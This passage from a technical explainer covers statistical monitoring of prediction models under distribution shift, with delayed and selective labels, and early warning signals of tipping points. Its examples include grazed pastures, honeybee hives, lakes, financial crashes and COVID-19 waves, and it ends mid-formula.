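Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated changes in the share of one class and found several weaknesses in the martingales. If the change happened before monitoring began and the test had no earlier data for comparison, the wealth did not grow, because the data were consistent with each other. When the test started with only 100 normal cases, many runs still missed a shift that reduced accuracy by more than 10 points. The martingales also behaved similarly whether a slow drift was harmful or harmless. The wealth can even fall after a change if the operator keeps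 adding new cases to the comparison set, because the new distribution comes to look normal.

### Adapting to harmless changes with WATCH

A conformal test martingale can also raise an alarm when a hospital merely starts to see more young patients, whose outcomes are easier to predict. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) designed the WATCH monitoring system to avoid such alarms. It uses two martingales, one of which tests only the inputs. When that martingale detects a change, WATCH uses importance weighting to make the old cases resemble the new ones.

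The main martingale then calculates its p-values with these weights, so it bets against a narrower claim, that P(Y|X) is unchanged and the weights are correct. A mild covariate shift is consistent with this claim and should not raise an alarm. The two martingales together suggest a diagnosis:

| Input martingale | Main martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | No alarm | Mild covariate shift |
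| Detects a change | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme for reweighting |
| No change detected | Alarm | Concept shift |

The second diagnosis is the least certain, because a concept shift combined with a mild covariate shift would produce the same pattern. Poorly estimated weights could also cause the alarm. New patients much older than any in the original data are an example of an extreme covariate shift.

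In medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues simulated a covariate shift that did not make the model's prediction intervals less reliable. An ordinary conformal martingale raised an alarm, but WATCH did not, and it produced narrower intervals that still contained the true value about 90% of the time. On photographs with altered brightness, WATCH raised an alarm for a severe change but not for a mild one that set off the ordinary martingale.

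They also measured detection delay after a concept shift, which the table gives as the average number of observations over 200 runs. In the first two columns of results, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. In the last two, the methods restart and have an average run length of 20,000.

| Dataset | WATCH | Podkopaev and Ramdas | WATCH, restarted | Podkopaev and Ramdas, restarted |
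|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was more than three times as fast as Podkopaev and Ramdas's test without restarts, but had a clear advantage on only one dataset when that test used restarts. Prinster and colleagues add that the restarted version takes much more computation. Ordinary conformal martingales were about as fast as WATCH, so the benefit of the weights is fewer unnecessary alarms. The two methods also test for different things. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test tracked how often the true value fell outside the prediction interval, here with a tolerance of zero. WATCH has no tolerance to set, so its alarm does not show that the risk has risen by an amount the operator cares about.

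Prinster and colleagues later corrected an error in the theory. In the first four versions of the paper, they claimed that the weighted p-values were independent for a very broad class of shifts. A counterexample with three observations showed that each p-value can be uniform while the third still depends on the second. A gambler could exploit that dependence, and Ville's inequality would no longer apply. The corrected theorem adds a condition called bag sufficiency, under which each new observation may depend on the values of past ones but not on their order. The covariate shifts that WATCH tests for meet this condition, so the correction narrows the general theory without affecting the experiments.

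### Labels that arrive late

A test based on labels cannot detect a change until labels from after the change arrive. Customers may take days or weeks to report a fraudulent card payment, and the outcome of a medical prediction may not be known for years. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this wait for labels the blind period, and adds that banks must also validate a new model before deploying it.

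If every label takes the same time to arrive, the guarantees still hold, but for older predictions. With a delay of 90 days, today's lower bound describes the model's average risk up to 90 days ago. The 13-day detection delay in the earlier example becomes 103 days.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) distinguishes this lag from bias. An estimate only lags if neither the delay nor the choice of cases to label depends on the model or the true label. It is biased if one outcome becomes known sooner than the other.

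Suppose 1% of payments are fraudulent, and a model misses 30% of these and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate payments. Its error rate is 1.3%. If customers report fraud within 10 days but the bank treats a payment as legitimate only after 90 days without a complaint, all the labels in the first 90 days are for fraud. The measured error is then 30%, and a test that uses each label as it arrives could raise a false alarm. The bank can avoid this by leaving out every payment less than 90 days old, even those already reported as fraud.

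Prati and de Faria propose a faster correction, which counts each unlabelled case using the model's calibrated probabilities until its label arrives. On real data, this recovered recall (the share of positives that the model catches) in some settings but only partly corrected other measures. The correction can fail during a concept shift, when an operator most needs it, because the shift also makes the old calibration wrong.

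### Labels that exist only for some cases

A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it gives them a loan, and a hospital learns a test result only if a doctor orders the test. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls outcomes that are known only for an accepted group *selective labels*. (Decisions can also change the outcomes themselves, which is a separate problem.)

*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) describes how a useful model can appear to deteriorate for this reason. Suppose a model is wrong for 2% of 600 clear cases and 20% of 400 ambiguous ones, which gives an overall error rate of 9.2%. If doctors come to trust the model and test only 100 of the clear cases but still test all 400 ambiguous ones, the error rate among tested patients is 82/500 = 16.4%. With a tolerance of 5 points, this could raise an alarm although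 the model is as accurate as before.

A random audit solves the problem. If the hospital chooses the 100 clear cases at random, each represents six patients, and the weighted error rate is (80 + 6 · 2)/1,000 = 9.2%. The margin of error is wider, because a single error can now count six times. Prati and de Faria consider a lender that observes every approved applicant and approves a random share of those it would otherwise reject. If that share is zero, the lender cannot tell from the data how the model performs on rejected applicants.

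Rare outcomes make audits slow. If 1% of cases are positive and the operator labels a random 10% of cases, Prati and de Faria's formula implies that a window must contain about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of including at least one labelled positive. Any label delay lengthens the window further.

Without an audit, each guarantee covers less than it appears to. Podkopaev and Ramdas's bounds apply to the average risk among labelled cases, so they limit false alarms only for that group. Prediction-powered monitoring loses its guarantee for the whole population because it corrects the synthetic labels using unrepresentative cases. A conformal test martingale may raise an alarm when the only change is in which cases receive labels.

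WATCH can compensate for selective labelling if the choice of cases depends only on recorded inputs, because P(Y|X) is then the same among labelled cases as among all cases, and the selection looks like a covariate shift. It cannot compensate if the choice also depends on something unrecorded. For example, if doctors begin to order a test only for patients who look unwell, and nobody records how patients look, WATCH may report a concept shift even though the relation between the recorded inputs and the illness has not changed across all the hospital's patients.

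## How a slowly weakening system can signal an abrupt change

All the detection methods described so far need data from after a change, so the alarm always comes late. Some systems weaken gradually before they change abruptly, and a statistic that tracks the weakening can serve as an early warning signal. The theory comes from dynamical systems, and researchers have applied it mainly to climate and ecosystems. It covers only some kinds of abrupt change, so an operator has to know what is driving the data before relying on such a signal.

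### Stable states and tipping points

A model of a grazed pasture shows how a slow change can have a sudden effect. It is one of several systems that Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, simulates. If x is the amount of grass and u is the maximum rate at which animals eat it, then

dx/dt = x(1 − x/10) − u · x²/(1 + x²).

The first term is growth, which slows as the pasture fills up, and the second is grazing. The pasture is in equilibrium when the two are equal. An equilibrium is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance.

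When u = 2, the pasture has stable equilibria at 7.3 and 0.7 and an unstable one at 2.0, which is a threshold. The grass grows back to 7.3 if it starts at 2.1, but dwindles to 0.7 if it starts at 1.9. As grazing increases, the upper stable equilibrium falls and the threshold rises. They meet at 4.8 when u reaches 2.604, and both disappear. Mathematicians call this a *fold bifurcation*. A bifurcation is a point at which a small change in conditions alters the number or stability of a system's equilibria.

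Past this tipping point, the grass collapses to about 0.4. Reducing u to 2.5 would not bring it back, because the lower equilibrium is still stable there. The pasture recovers only when u falls below about 1.79. *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* (Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues, 2025) attributes this kind of tipping point to positive feedback. In the pasture, the feedback occurs because the animals eat a larger share of the remaining grass as it thins from its upper equilibrium.

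### Critical slowing down

Near a stable equilibrium, a simple equation describes how a system responds to small random shocks:

dy = −a y dt + s dW.

Here y is the distance from equilibrium, a is the return rate, s is the strength of the shocks, and dW is random noise that is independent from moment to moment. As the system approaches a fold, a falls towards zero, so the system recovers more and more slowly, which is called critical slowing down.

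Without shocks, a displacement shrinks by a factor of exp(−aΔ) over an interval Δ. With shocks, successive observations follow

y_{n+1} = φ y_n + e_n, where φ = exp(−aΔ).

The new shock e_n is independent of y_n, so φ is the lag-1 autocorrelation. The variance V follows from a balance. In a short time dt, the pull towards equilibrium reduces the variance by 2aV dt and the shocks add s² dt. These are equal when

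V = s²/(2a).

If a falls from 1 to 0.1 and observations are one time unit apart, the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90 and the variance rises tenfold.

The table applies these formulas to the pasture, taking a week as the time unit and s = 0.05.

| Grazing rate u | Grass at equilibrium | Return rate a | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.9 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.0016 |
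| 2.0 | 7.3 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.0026 |
| 2.5 | 5.8 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.0065 |
| 2.6 | 5.0 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.0325 |

Much of the rise in autocorrelation comes late. Increasing u from 1 to 2 covers more than 60% of the distance to the tipping point but raises the autocorrelation only from 0.46 to 0.62.

The variance also rises if the shocks become stronger, even if the return rate stays the same. The autocorrelation φ does not depend on the shock strength s, but it does depend on the time Δ between measurements. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, therefore prefer to estimate the return rate itself, a = −ln(φ)/Δ.

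### Measuring the slowdown

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Remove the long-term trend from the series by subtracting a smoothed version of it.
2. Calculate the variance and lag-1 autocorrelation of what remains in a rolling window.
3. Summarise the trend in each indicator with Kendall's τ.
4. Compare τ with its values for artificial series that have no critical slowing down.

Each step can distort the result. If the smoothed curve follows the data too closely, subtracting it removes the slow fluctuations that critical slowing down produces. If the curve is too stiff, part of the trend remains and raises both indicators, because neighbouring values then tend to lie on the same side of the average.

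The window must be long enough to give a reliable estimate and short enough for a trend to show across the series. *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning* (2023) used windows of half the series, which worked better than windows of a quarter. With 500 observations, that gives 251 windows, but each shares 249 of its 250 observations with the next, and only the first and last windows share none. A smooth rise across the windows is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks.

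Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of points in the indicator series in which the later value is higher, minus the share in which it is lower. For the values 0.50, 0.55, 0.53, 0.60 and 0.65, nine of the ten pairs rise and one falls, so τ is 0.8. Masuda points out that no value of τ is high enough to imply a tipping point, and that τ does not measure how far away one is. In simulations of a process with steadily growing noise but no tipping point, τ for the variance averaged 0.87, which was higher than in any of the systems that did approach a bifurcation.

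The artificial series in the fourth step are called surrogates. A common method breaks the original series into waves of different frequencies, shifts each wave by a random amount and adds the waves back together. This preserves the overall autocorrelation but destroys any systematic change in it. If 30 of 1,000 surrogates have a τ at least as high as that of the real series, the p-value is about 3%. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues caution in *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) that such surrogates may be unsuitable if the data have gaps.

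Surrogates also cannot rule out that an indicator rose because people changed how they collected the data. Rietkerk and colleagues showed this with artificial noise that had no critical slowing down. When they interpolated between measurements that became more frequent over time, the variance rose significantly. When they averaged a growing number of series, the autocorrelation rose instead. In both cases the other indicator did not rise, which can help an analyst recognise the problem. But when they gave the noise an upward trend and recorded it only above a threshold, both indicators rose.

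Testing many series is another source of false alarms. Rietkerk and colleagues looked for rising indicators at every location in a climate simulation, over a period that included a huge volcanic eruption in 1257. The autocorrelation rose significantly over 20% of the Earth's surface and the variance over 24%, although each local test had a 5% false alarm rate. Nearby places have similar weather, so their false alarms tend to occur together. After allowing for this, the researchers found neither result significant.

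Analysts can also produce false alarms by trying several filters and windows and reporting the combination with the clearest trend. Rietkerk and colleagues recommend limiting these choices and basing them on independent knowledge, such as how quickly the system normally recovers.

### When the theory applies

Du Plessis and colleagues set out four conditions for using critical slowing down to anticipate a transition:

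- The system passes slowly through a bifurcation at which a stable equilibrium loses its stability.
- The noise is simple, typically independent from moment to moment, and small enough for the linear equation to hold until the transition.
- The data are accurate, frequent and plentiful enough to estimate the return rate.
- The system is close enough to the bifurcation for a standard local approximation to hold, and outside conditions change slowly and in a consistent direction.

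They add that it is often unclear how to check these conditions. The third is harder to meet than it sounds. In the pasture at u = 2, the true autocorrelation is 0.62. An estimate from 100 weekly observations has a standard error of about 0.08, so it could easily fall anywhere from 0.47 to 0.78. Those values correspond to return rates of 0.76 and 0.25, a range that covers most of the decline between u = 1 and u = 2.5.

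Systems with cycles can violate the first condition, because their normal state is not an equilibrium. A system may also approach a *Hopf bifurcation*, where oscillations replace a steady state. The scalar equation for y cannot represent oscillations, and lag-1 autocorrelation can fall before such a transition instead of rising.

### Abrupt changes that give no warning

In *noise-induced tipping*, random fluctuations push a system over a threshold while its stable state still exists. At u = 2.6, the upper equilibrium of the pasture is 5.0 and the threshold is 4.6. The formula gives fluctuations with a standard deviation of 0.18, so a swing of two and a half standard deviations is enough to cause a collapse. If grazing has been constant, so has the return rate, and neither indicator will show a trend beforehand.

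A single outside shock can have the same effect. At u = 2.5, a drought that killed 40% of the grass would reduce it from 5.8 to 3.5, below the threshold of 3.7, and the pasture would collapse. At u = 2, the pasture would recover from the same drought. Critical slowing down could therefore indicate that the pasture had become more vulnerable, but not that a drought was coming.

*Rate-induced tipping* happens when conditions change faster than the system can follow. A stable state may exist at every moment, but it moves so quickly that the system falls behind and ends up on the wrong side of the threshold. This can happen without any fall in the return rate near the stable state. Fast change also makes an ordinary bifurcation harder to detect in advance. If grazing rose from 2.0 to 2.7 in five weeks, the pasture would pass the tipping point with only a few observations to show the slowdown.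 Even then, the pasture might survive if grazing fell again quickly enough.

Rietkerk and colleagues say that early warning signals cannot anticipate noise-induced or rate-induced tipping. Du Plessis and colleagues agree that the standard indicators are unsuitable for rapid change, but say that an analyst with a reliable process model of the system can instead calculate where the moving threshold lies and measure the system's distance from it. This generally requires knowing the system's current state and how outside conditions will change.

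### Slowing down without a tipping point

The signal can also appear when no abrupt change is coming. Rietkerk and colleagues simulated a simple model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of ocean currents, as more fresh water entered it. The circulation approached a tipping point when a positive feedback was strong, but changed smoothly and reversibly when the feedback was weak. Autocorrelation and variance rose significantly in both cases.

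A significant trend is therefore different from a high probability of tipping. By Bayes' theorem,

odds of tipping after the signal = odds before it × P(signal if tipping is near) / P(signal if it is not).

Rietkerk and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an analyst observes a Kendall's τ of 0.3, which is significant at the 5% level when compared with stationary noise. In their simulations, that value was only 0.191 times as likely when the circulation was approaching a tipping point as when it was changing smoothly. If experts had initially judged a smooth change twice as likely as tipping, the observation would reduce the odds of tipping from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.191 ≈ 0.096, and the probability from one in three to about 9%. They chose the inputs arbitrarily, so the result is not an estimate for the real Atlantic, but it shows how a statistically significant warning can lower the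 probability of tipping.

### From a trend to a forecast

A forecast that a system will tip at some unspecified time can never be proved wrong. Ashwin and colleagues therefore ask whether the system will tip within a fixed period, such as the next 300 weeks.

Their method relies on how the return rate behaves near a fold. The simplest equation with a fold is dx/dt = p + x², where p is the slowly changing condition. For negative p, the stable equilibrium is x = −√(−p), and the return rate there is a = 2√(−p). Squaring gives a² = −4p, so if p rises steadily, a² falls to zero in a straight line. The forecast has three steps:

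1. Estimate a² in a rolling window and fit a straight line to its recent values. Let β₀ be the line's current value and β₁ its slope.
2. Extend the line to the end of the horizon Δ, which gives C = β₀ + β₁Δ.
3. Predict tipping if C is at or below a threshold κ. A higher κ catches more transitions but gives more false alarms.

Suppose grazing in the pasture rises by 0.001 a week, from u = 1 in week 0 to u = 2 in week 1,000. Over that time a² falls from 0.609 to 0.224, or by 0.000385 a week. With a horizon of 300 weeks, C is 0.224 − 0.116 = 0.108, so a threshold of zero gives no alarm. With a horizon of 600 weeks, C is −0.007, so the method predicts tipping. The extrapolated line reaches zero in week 1,581, close to the true tipping point in week 1,604.

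This calculation uses exact return rates and the right type of bifurcation. Before a Hopf bifurcation, *a* falls linearly, rather than *a*². An analyst who wrongly assumed this pattern for the pasture would predict tipping in about week 2,540, more than 900 weeks too late.

Ashwin and colleagues tested the method on simulations in which conditions changed steadily, some of which crossed a fold and some of which stopped short. It distinguished the two groups well when the transition was near and the horizon short. Its skill fell quickly with longer horizons or earlier forecasts, even in this idealised case. They also give examples of three ways in which extrapolation can fail:

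- **The outside conditions reverse.** In one simulation, conditions moved towards the tipping point and turned back just before reaching it. The method correctly measured the falling return rate, but predicted a transition that never happened.
- **A different process controls the slowest recovery.** In a system with two variables, a² stayed near 8 until about 30 time units before the transition, because the slowest recovery belonged to a process that was not weakening. The process that would cause the transition was still recovering faster, so its decline did not show until it became the slower of the two.
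- **The approaching tipping point is not the one that matters.** One system passed two folds in succession. A trend measured before the first could not predict the second, because the system had not yet entered the region where the approximation for the second fold was valid. If the first transition is small and the second large, the method may give no useful warning of the large one.

A related problem arises when a slow system drives a faster one. If the slow system tips, conditions for the faster one can suddenly start changing more quickly. The faster system may then be predictable only while the slow one is already tipping, even if the original cause was gradual.

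### Flickering between states

Strong noise makes critical slowing down harder to measure, but it can produce a different signal called *flickering*, in which the system switches repeatedly between two stable states before settling in one. Flickering shows that both states exist and that ordinary noise can carry the system across the threshold.

In *Echoes Before Collapse*, Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025) trained neural networks to recognise flickering, using 2,000 simulated series with it and 2,000 without. They then tested the networks on six simulated systems not in the training data. In the flickering series, conditions moved slowly towards a tipping point. In the others, conditions were constant but the noise temporarily grew stronger, so variance rose in both groups. Variance distinguished the groups little better than chance in most systems, while the networks did much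 better in all six. Because the comparison was designed so that variance would rise in both groups, it does not show how the two methods would compare when the strength of the noise is constant.

The researchers also tested the networks on five real records, four of the body temperature of dormice entering hibernation and one of an ancient change in African climate. The networks gave a warning for three of the transitions and missed the other two, both in dormice, perhaps because the temperature spikes were spaced differently from those in the training data. All five records ended in a transition, so they can't be used to estimate the false alarm rate. Many transitions also happen without flickering.

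### Forecasting from variance alone

A rising variance is ambiguous, but the shape of the rise contains more information. Near a fold, a is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to the tipping point, so the variance s²/(2a) grows as that distance to the power −½. Before a Hopf bifurcation the power is −1. Masuda's method, TIPMOC, looks for this accelerating curve:

1. Measure the variance at successive values of the changing condition u.
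2. Fit a straight line and the curve V(u) = A(u_c − u)^(−γ) + B, where u_c is the estimated tipping point.
3. Compare the two fits using a score that penalises the curve for its extra parameters.
4. Raise an alarm when the curve's score is better by at least 10 points three times in a row.

Masuda ran 100 simulations of each system, with at most 50 values of u and 100 observations at each. The last column of the table gives the share of detected cases in which the estimated tipping point was off by at most 10% of the distance between the starting value of u and the true tipping point.

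| Simulated system | Detected before the tipping point | Location within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Two stable states, even steps in u | 100% | 70% |
| Same, unknown uneven steps | 93% | 59% |
| Same, uneven steps and autocorrelated noise | 99% | 32% |
| Grazed pasture with a fold | 99% | 91% |
| Grazed pasture with a smooth transition | 96% | 59% |
| Predator and prey, onset of oscillations | 100% | 21% |
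| Network of 100 interacting species | 99% | 55% |

TIPMOC was therefore much better at detecting an approaching bifurcation than at locating it. Early alarms tended to put the tipping point too early, which limited their usefulness.

TIPMOC raised no false alarms in 100 runs of each of two systems without a bifurcation. In one of these, the variance rose in a straight line, which is the alternative that TIPMOC tests against. A variance that accelerated for some other reason, such as shocks that grew stronger at an increasing rate, would be a harder test. TIPMOC also raised an alarm in 96% of runs of the smooth transition in the table, so an alarm does not imply that the coming change will be abrupt. Masuda did not apply the method to real data, noting little experimental evidence that variance follows such a curve near real tipping points.

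### Deep learning classifiers

Neural networks can look for several signs of an approaching bifurcation at once. Bury, Sujith and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*, trained one on hundreds of thousands of time series simulated from randomly generated equations. For each series, it estimated the probability of a fold, a Hopf bifurcation, a *transcritical bifurcation* (usually a smooth transition) or no transition. The researchers reasoned that different systems behave alike near the same type of bifurcation, so a network trained on simulations should also work on real systems.

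On simulated series held back from training, the network had an F1 score of 84% for series of 500 points and 88% for series of 1,500. Bury and colleagues then compared it with variance and autocorrelation on eight datasets from three models and three real systems. The network clearly outperformed both on six. On a seventh, ancient climate records, it did about as well as autocorrelation. On the eighth, the number of infected people in a disease model, all three methods were little better than chance. The network also usually identified the type of transition, which variance and autocorrelation are not designed to do. All three methods had an advantage on the real systems, because the researchers had chosen ones in which earlier studies had reported critical slowing down.

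There is some evidence that such networks learn the features that theory predicts. *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* trained separate networks on folds, Hopf bifurcations and transcritical bifurcations, and each was best at predicting tipping points of the type it was trained on. Two other bifurcations differ in detail but have the same pattern of slowing recovery. Networks trained on either one performed about equally well when tested on one of the two.

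But a network can also learn accidental features of its training data, as the classifiers in earlier sections learned backgrounds and hospital tags. Bury and colleagues removed the trend from every training series with the same smoothing filter. Bauch and Anand, two of the original researchers, acknowledged in *Reply to Dablander and Bury* that the network had learned features of that filter as well as features of bifurcations. It could therefore misclassify a series with no trend if someone had prepared that series with a different filter. They recommended using the same filter in training, testing and application, and including more types of bifurcation and noise in the training data.

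Du Plessis and colleagues report that these classifiers can give earlier warning than critical slowing down but remain prone to false positives, especially on cases unlike their training data. A network may even assign a probability of 1 to tipping well before it happens. It is unclear what this probability means when a reversal in conditions could still prevent the transition. Newer networks can predict some noise-induced and rate-induced transitions with reasonable skill, at least in systems similar to those used to develop them. Du Plessis and colleagues stress that, for practical use, the training data must include a representative range of series in which no transition occurs. Otherwise, a network may misclassify an ordinary seasonal swing or a change of measuring instrument as an approaching transition.

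## How well early warning signals have predicted real transitions

An indicator that rises before simulated transitions may still be useless in the field. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, set out three requirements for a useful signal:

- The system can undergo a transition that critical slowing down precedes.
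- The available measurements are long, frequent and accurate enough to reveal the slowdown.
- The signal distinguishes systems that will change from those that will not, early enough to be useful.

They tested all three on honeybee colonies, which can collapse within a year or two of infestation by the mite *Varroa destructor*.

### Honeybee colonies

Bee colonies met the first requirement, at least in theory. Proverbio and colleagues analysed three models in which a colony shrinks as the death rate of its foraging bees rises, and dies out once that rate passes a critical value. This collapse is a transcritical bifurcation, so variance and autocorrelation should rise before it.

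To test the second requirement, the researchers simulated the simplest model at ten death rates, from 0.25 to 0.35 a day. They sampled the colony's size at intervals ranging from 0.1 to 200 days and checked whether its variance and lag-1 autocorrelation rose with the death rate. With a year of data at each death rate, neither indicator showed a lasting significant trend at any sampling interval. Both trends became significant once the records reached about 1,600 days, provided the observations were less than 100 days apart. A real colony would not stay at one death rate for four years, let alone at ten rates in turn. More frequent sampling cannot make up for a short record, because observations a few hours apart are almost identical.

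For the third requirement, the researchers used temperatures recorded every 20 minutes in ten hives in northern Italy from August to November 2018. They had treated five of the hives against mites. Four of the five untreated colonies collapsed, and the other six colonies survived.

The researchers used a *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve to measure how well each indicator's trend separated collapsing colonies from surviving ones. The curve plots the share of collapsing colonies that trigger a warning against the share of surviving colonies that do, for every possible warning threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

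| Indicator | AUC, daily averages | AUC, 20-minute data |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Daily minimum temperature | Not tested | 0.48 |

Mean temperature did slightly better than the standard indicators, which is plausible because a weakening colony has trouble keeping its hive warm. But if each hive contributed one score, its AUC of 0.66 from four collapses and six survivors would have a standard error of about 0.19, so even this result is consistent with chance. All four collapsed colonies came from the untreated site, so a difference between the groups could reflect the mites or the location rather than the approach of collapse.

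Proverbio and colleagues then chose the best threshold for mean temperature and raised an alarm when the trend stayed above it for five days. With the 20-minute data, all ten hives set off the alarm. With daily averages, all six survivors set it off, but only two of the four collapsing colonies did. Warnings tended to come later in the healthy hives. The researchers could not measure how much notice the alarms gave because the exact dates of collapse are unknown.

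The poor results may have several causes. All hives cool towards winter, and temperature sometimes stayed stable while a colony shrank. The fluctuations were already strongly autocorrelated, which left little room for a further rise. Mite infestations can also worsen too quickly for the theory to apply.

### Real transitions that gave a warning

Some real systems have shown the expected signals. In a three-year experiment, Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a lake in Wisconsin until its food web changed. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* reports that variance and autocorrelation rose as the lake approached the transition. The warnings appeared more than a year before the change was complete. This is unusually good evidence because the researchers caused the transition and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. But they also controlled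 the pressure on the lake, which made the gradual change that the theory requires much more likely.

The same review describes another lake whose sediment recorded flickering between clear and turbid water years before the lake became permanently turbid.

Ancient climate records provide further support. Dakos and colleagues (2008), in *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, found that autocorrelation rose before all eight abrupt shifts they examined. The records are indirect evidence from sources such as sediments and ice, and Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, cautions that the quality of such evidence is uncertain and changes over time. Dakos and colleagues also chose records that ended in a shift, so their results can't show how often rising autocorrelation is a false alarm.

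### Nine lakes

O’Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, analysed plankton records from nine lakes, including records without transitions. They studied phytoplankton (mostly algae) and zooplankton (tiny animals) separately. They counted a change as a critical transition only if they found an abrupt shift over time, a matching jump in response to environmental conditions, and evidence of two alternative states. Only four of the 18 plankton groups qualified, although several others had changed abruptly. The classification is a best guess, because observations alone cannot fully establish the cause of a shift.

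The study included 44 time series that led up to a critical transition and 242 that did not. It used whichever method of removing trends and seasonal patterns worked best on the lakes with transitions, so its results should be close to the best case.

The most successful approach combined several species and used all the data available up to each date. Its estimated probability of a correct classification was 59% with monthly data (95% interval 38% to 77%) and 71% with yearly data (95% interval 47% to 87%). The traditional approach, which calculates indicators for one species at a time in a rolling window, was right only 29% of the time with yearly data.

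These overall figures hide large differences between the two kinds of error. The table shows monthly results for EWSNet, a neural network for predicting transitions, and for the most consistent indicator, which measures autocorrelation across several species.

| Method | Correct when a transition followed | Correct when none followed |
|---|---|---|
| EWSNet, trained on unscaled data | 92% | 20% |
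| EWSNet, trained on scaled data | 12% | 77% |
| Autocorrelation across species | 62% | 49% |

The first version of EWSNet gave a warning in almost every case, with or without a transition, so it would have looked excellent in a test that included only transitions. O'Brien and colleagues tested it as a general tool, without adapting it to lake data as its developers recommend.

### Financial crashes

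Researchers disagree about whether market crashes are critical transitions. Kozłowska, Gubiec and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical symptoms of catastrophic bifurcation transitions on financial markets*, reported slowing down and flickering in daily prices during a bubble around the global financial crisis. But one well-chosen episode cannot show how often the same pattern appears without a crash.

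Guttal and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of critical slowing down suggests that financial meltdowns are not critical transitions*, examined five American and European stock indices over the past century. None of the indices showed slower recovery from disturbances before major crashes, but variance rose in all of them. The researchers suggest that increasingly strong shocks pushed the markets over a threshold, which would explain why variance rose without slower recovery. They also warn of false alarms, because variance can rise without a crash.

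More recent evidence comes from cryptocurrency markets, where falling prices can force indebted traders to sell, which lowers prices further. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) compared seven such cascades and found that their warning signals differed. An indicator's success in one crash therefore gives little reason to expect it to work in the next.

### COVID-19 resurgences

An epidemic can grow when each infected person infects more than one other person on average. Crossing this threshold is a transcritical bifurcation, so in theory case numbers should fluctuate more, and more slowly, beforehand.

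*Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave* (Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2022) tested ten indicators in 27 European countries. Theory predicted that nine of the ten would rise. Indicators rose significantly in only 22 of the 270 combinations of country and indicator, and fell significantly in 61. No country had more than three rising indicators, and 11 had none.

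The researchers used simulations to explain this result. When they held transmission at a low level for 200 days after the first wave, variance and autocorrelation rose before the second wave, as expected. When they held it there for only 50 days, both indicators initially fell, because cases from the first wave were still declining. Most European countries had a similarly short gap between waves. The signal failed because the epidemic had not settled into the stable state that the theory assumes.

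Other COVID-19 studies were more favourable. O'Brien and Clements (2021), in *Early warning signal reliability varies with COVID-19 waves*, found that a combination of variance, autocorrelation and skewness could predict rapid increases in cases across 24 countries, though its reliability differed between waves. Proverbio, Kemp and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of early warning signals for disease re-emergence*, found that the signals could work when transmission rose slowly and extreme fluctuations were rare. They had selected countries with good data and a clear resurgence, to test whether the signals work in conditions where they should. Looker, Rock and Dyson (2025), in *Identifying COVID-19 peaks using early warning signals*, support using the signals to predict when infections will peak.

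These results are compatible if the signals work only under certain conditions. A health agency would then have to know that transmission was rising slowly before it could trust the signal, and that knowledge would already give it much of the warning it needed.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

The *prosecutor's fallacy* is the mistake of treating the probability of the evidence given a claim as the probability of the claim given the evidence. In research on early warning signals, it means treating the share of transitions that had a signal as the probability that a signal will be followed by a transition.

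Suppose a system has a 2% chance of a transition within the forecast period. A signal appears before 80% of transitions (its *sensitivity*) and in 10% of cases where no transition follows (its *false positive rate*). Among 1,000 such systems:

- 20 will have a transition, and 16 of these will show the signal.
- 980 will not have a transition, and 98 of these will show the signal.

The signal therefore appears in 114 systems, but only 16 of them, or 14%, tip. Someone who studied only the 20 transitions would find the signal in 80% of them and could easily conclude that a system with the signal will probably tip.

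The warning is still informative because it raises the probability of a transition from 2% to 14%. For half the warnings to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.6%. If the initial chance of a transition were 20% instead of 2%, 67% of warnings would be correct even with the original 10% false positive rate.

Studying only transitions can also make warning signals look more common than they are. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point and selected the runs that had crossed a threshold by chance. These runs showed apparent warning signals unusually often, because a system has to drift a long way in one direction to cross the threshold, and such a drift looks like slow recovery. A historical record chosen because it ended in a collapse can have the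 same bias.

### Measuring forecast skill

A fair test must include both systems that changed and systems that did not, judge them all over a fixed forecast period, and use more than one measure.

An ROC curve shows how a method's rates of missed transitions and false alarms change with the warning threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen system that later tips has a stronger signal than a randomly chosen one that does not. An analyst cannot use the AUC alone to choose a threshold or work out what share of warnings will be correct. Du Plessis and colleagues warn that it can be misleading when transitions are much rarer than non-transitions.

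*Informedness* measures performance at one chosen threshold:

informedness = sensitivity + specificity − 1,

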